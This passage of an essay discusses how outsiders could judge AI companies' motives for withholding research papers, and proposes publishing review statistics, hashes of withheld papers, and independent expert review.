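Outsiders can look at how much a company withholds for clues to its motive. A company worried about misuse should hold back only the dangerous details and try to warn people who could defend themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with cryptographic weaknesses. A company protecting a trade secret has no reason to warn anyone, and one protecting its reputation would prefer that nobody knew the paper existed.

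A decision's cost to the company is a less reliable guide. The two companies took on an expensive early change to their own systems, which suggests that they believed their warning. They also announced that their unreleased models could find flaws in the internet's cryptography, which is impressive publicity. As with GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, the announcement could be both sincere and good for business.

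A pattern across many papers would be more informative than any single case. Suppose a company reviews 200 papers in a year, 40 of which make it look bad, and blocks ten for safety reasons. If eight of the ten are unflattering, it has blocked 20 percent of the unflattering papers and only 1.25 percent of the others. The company would need to explain that gap. It might have a good explanation, because a paper that reveals a serious flaw in its product is both unflattering and useful to attackers. In that case, the company would be able to show that it published most of those papers after fixing the flaws.

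No outsider can do this calculation today, because companies don't publish the numbers. They could report every year how many papers they reviewed, delayed and stopped, and for which of the four purposes, without revealing the papers' contents. They could also publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each withheld paper. When the paper appeared, anyone could confirm that the company hadn't rewritten it, as long as the hash function was still secure.

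In a case as serious as the cryptographic one, someone independent needs to read the paper itself. A few academic cryptographers could do this on terms like those of METR's November reviews of Anthropic. They would see the methods, keep them confidential, and say publicly whether the danger justified the secrecy. They could reassess this each year until secrecy was no longer justified.
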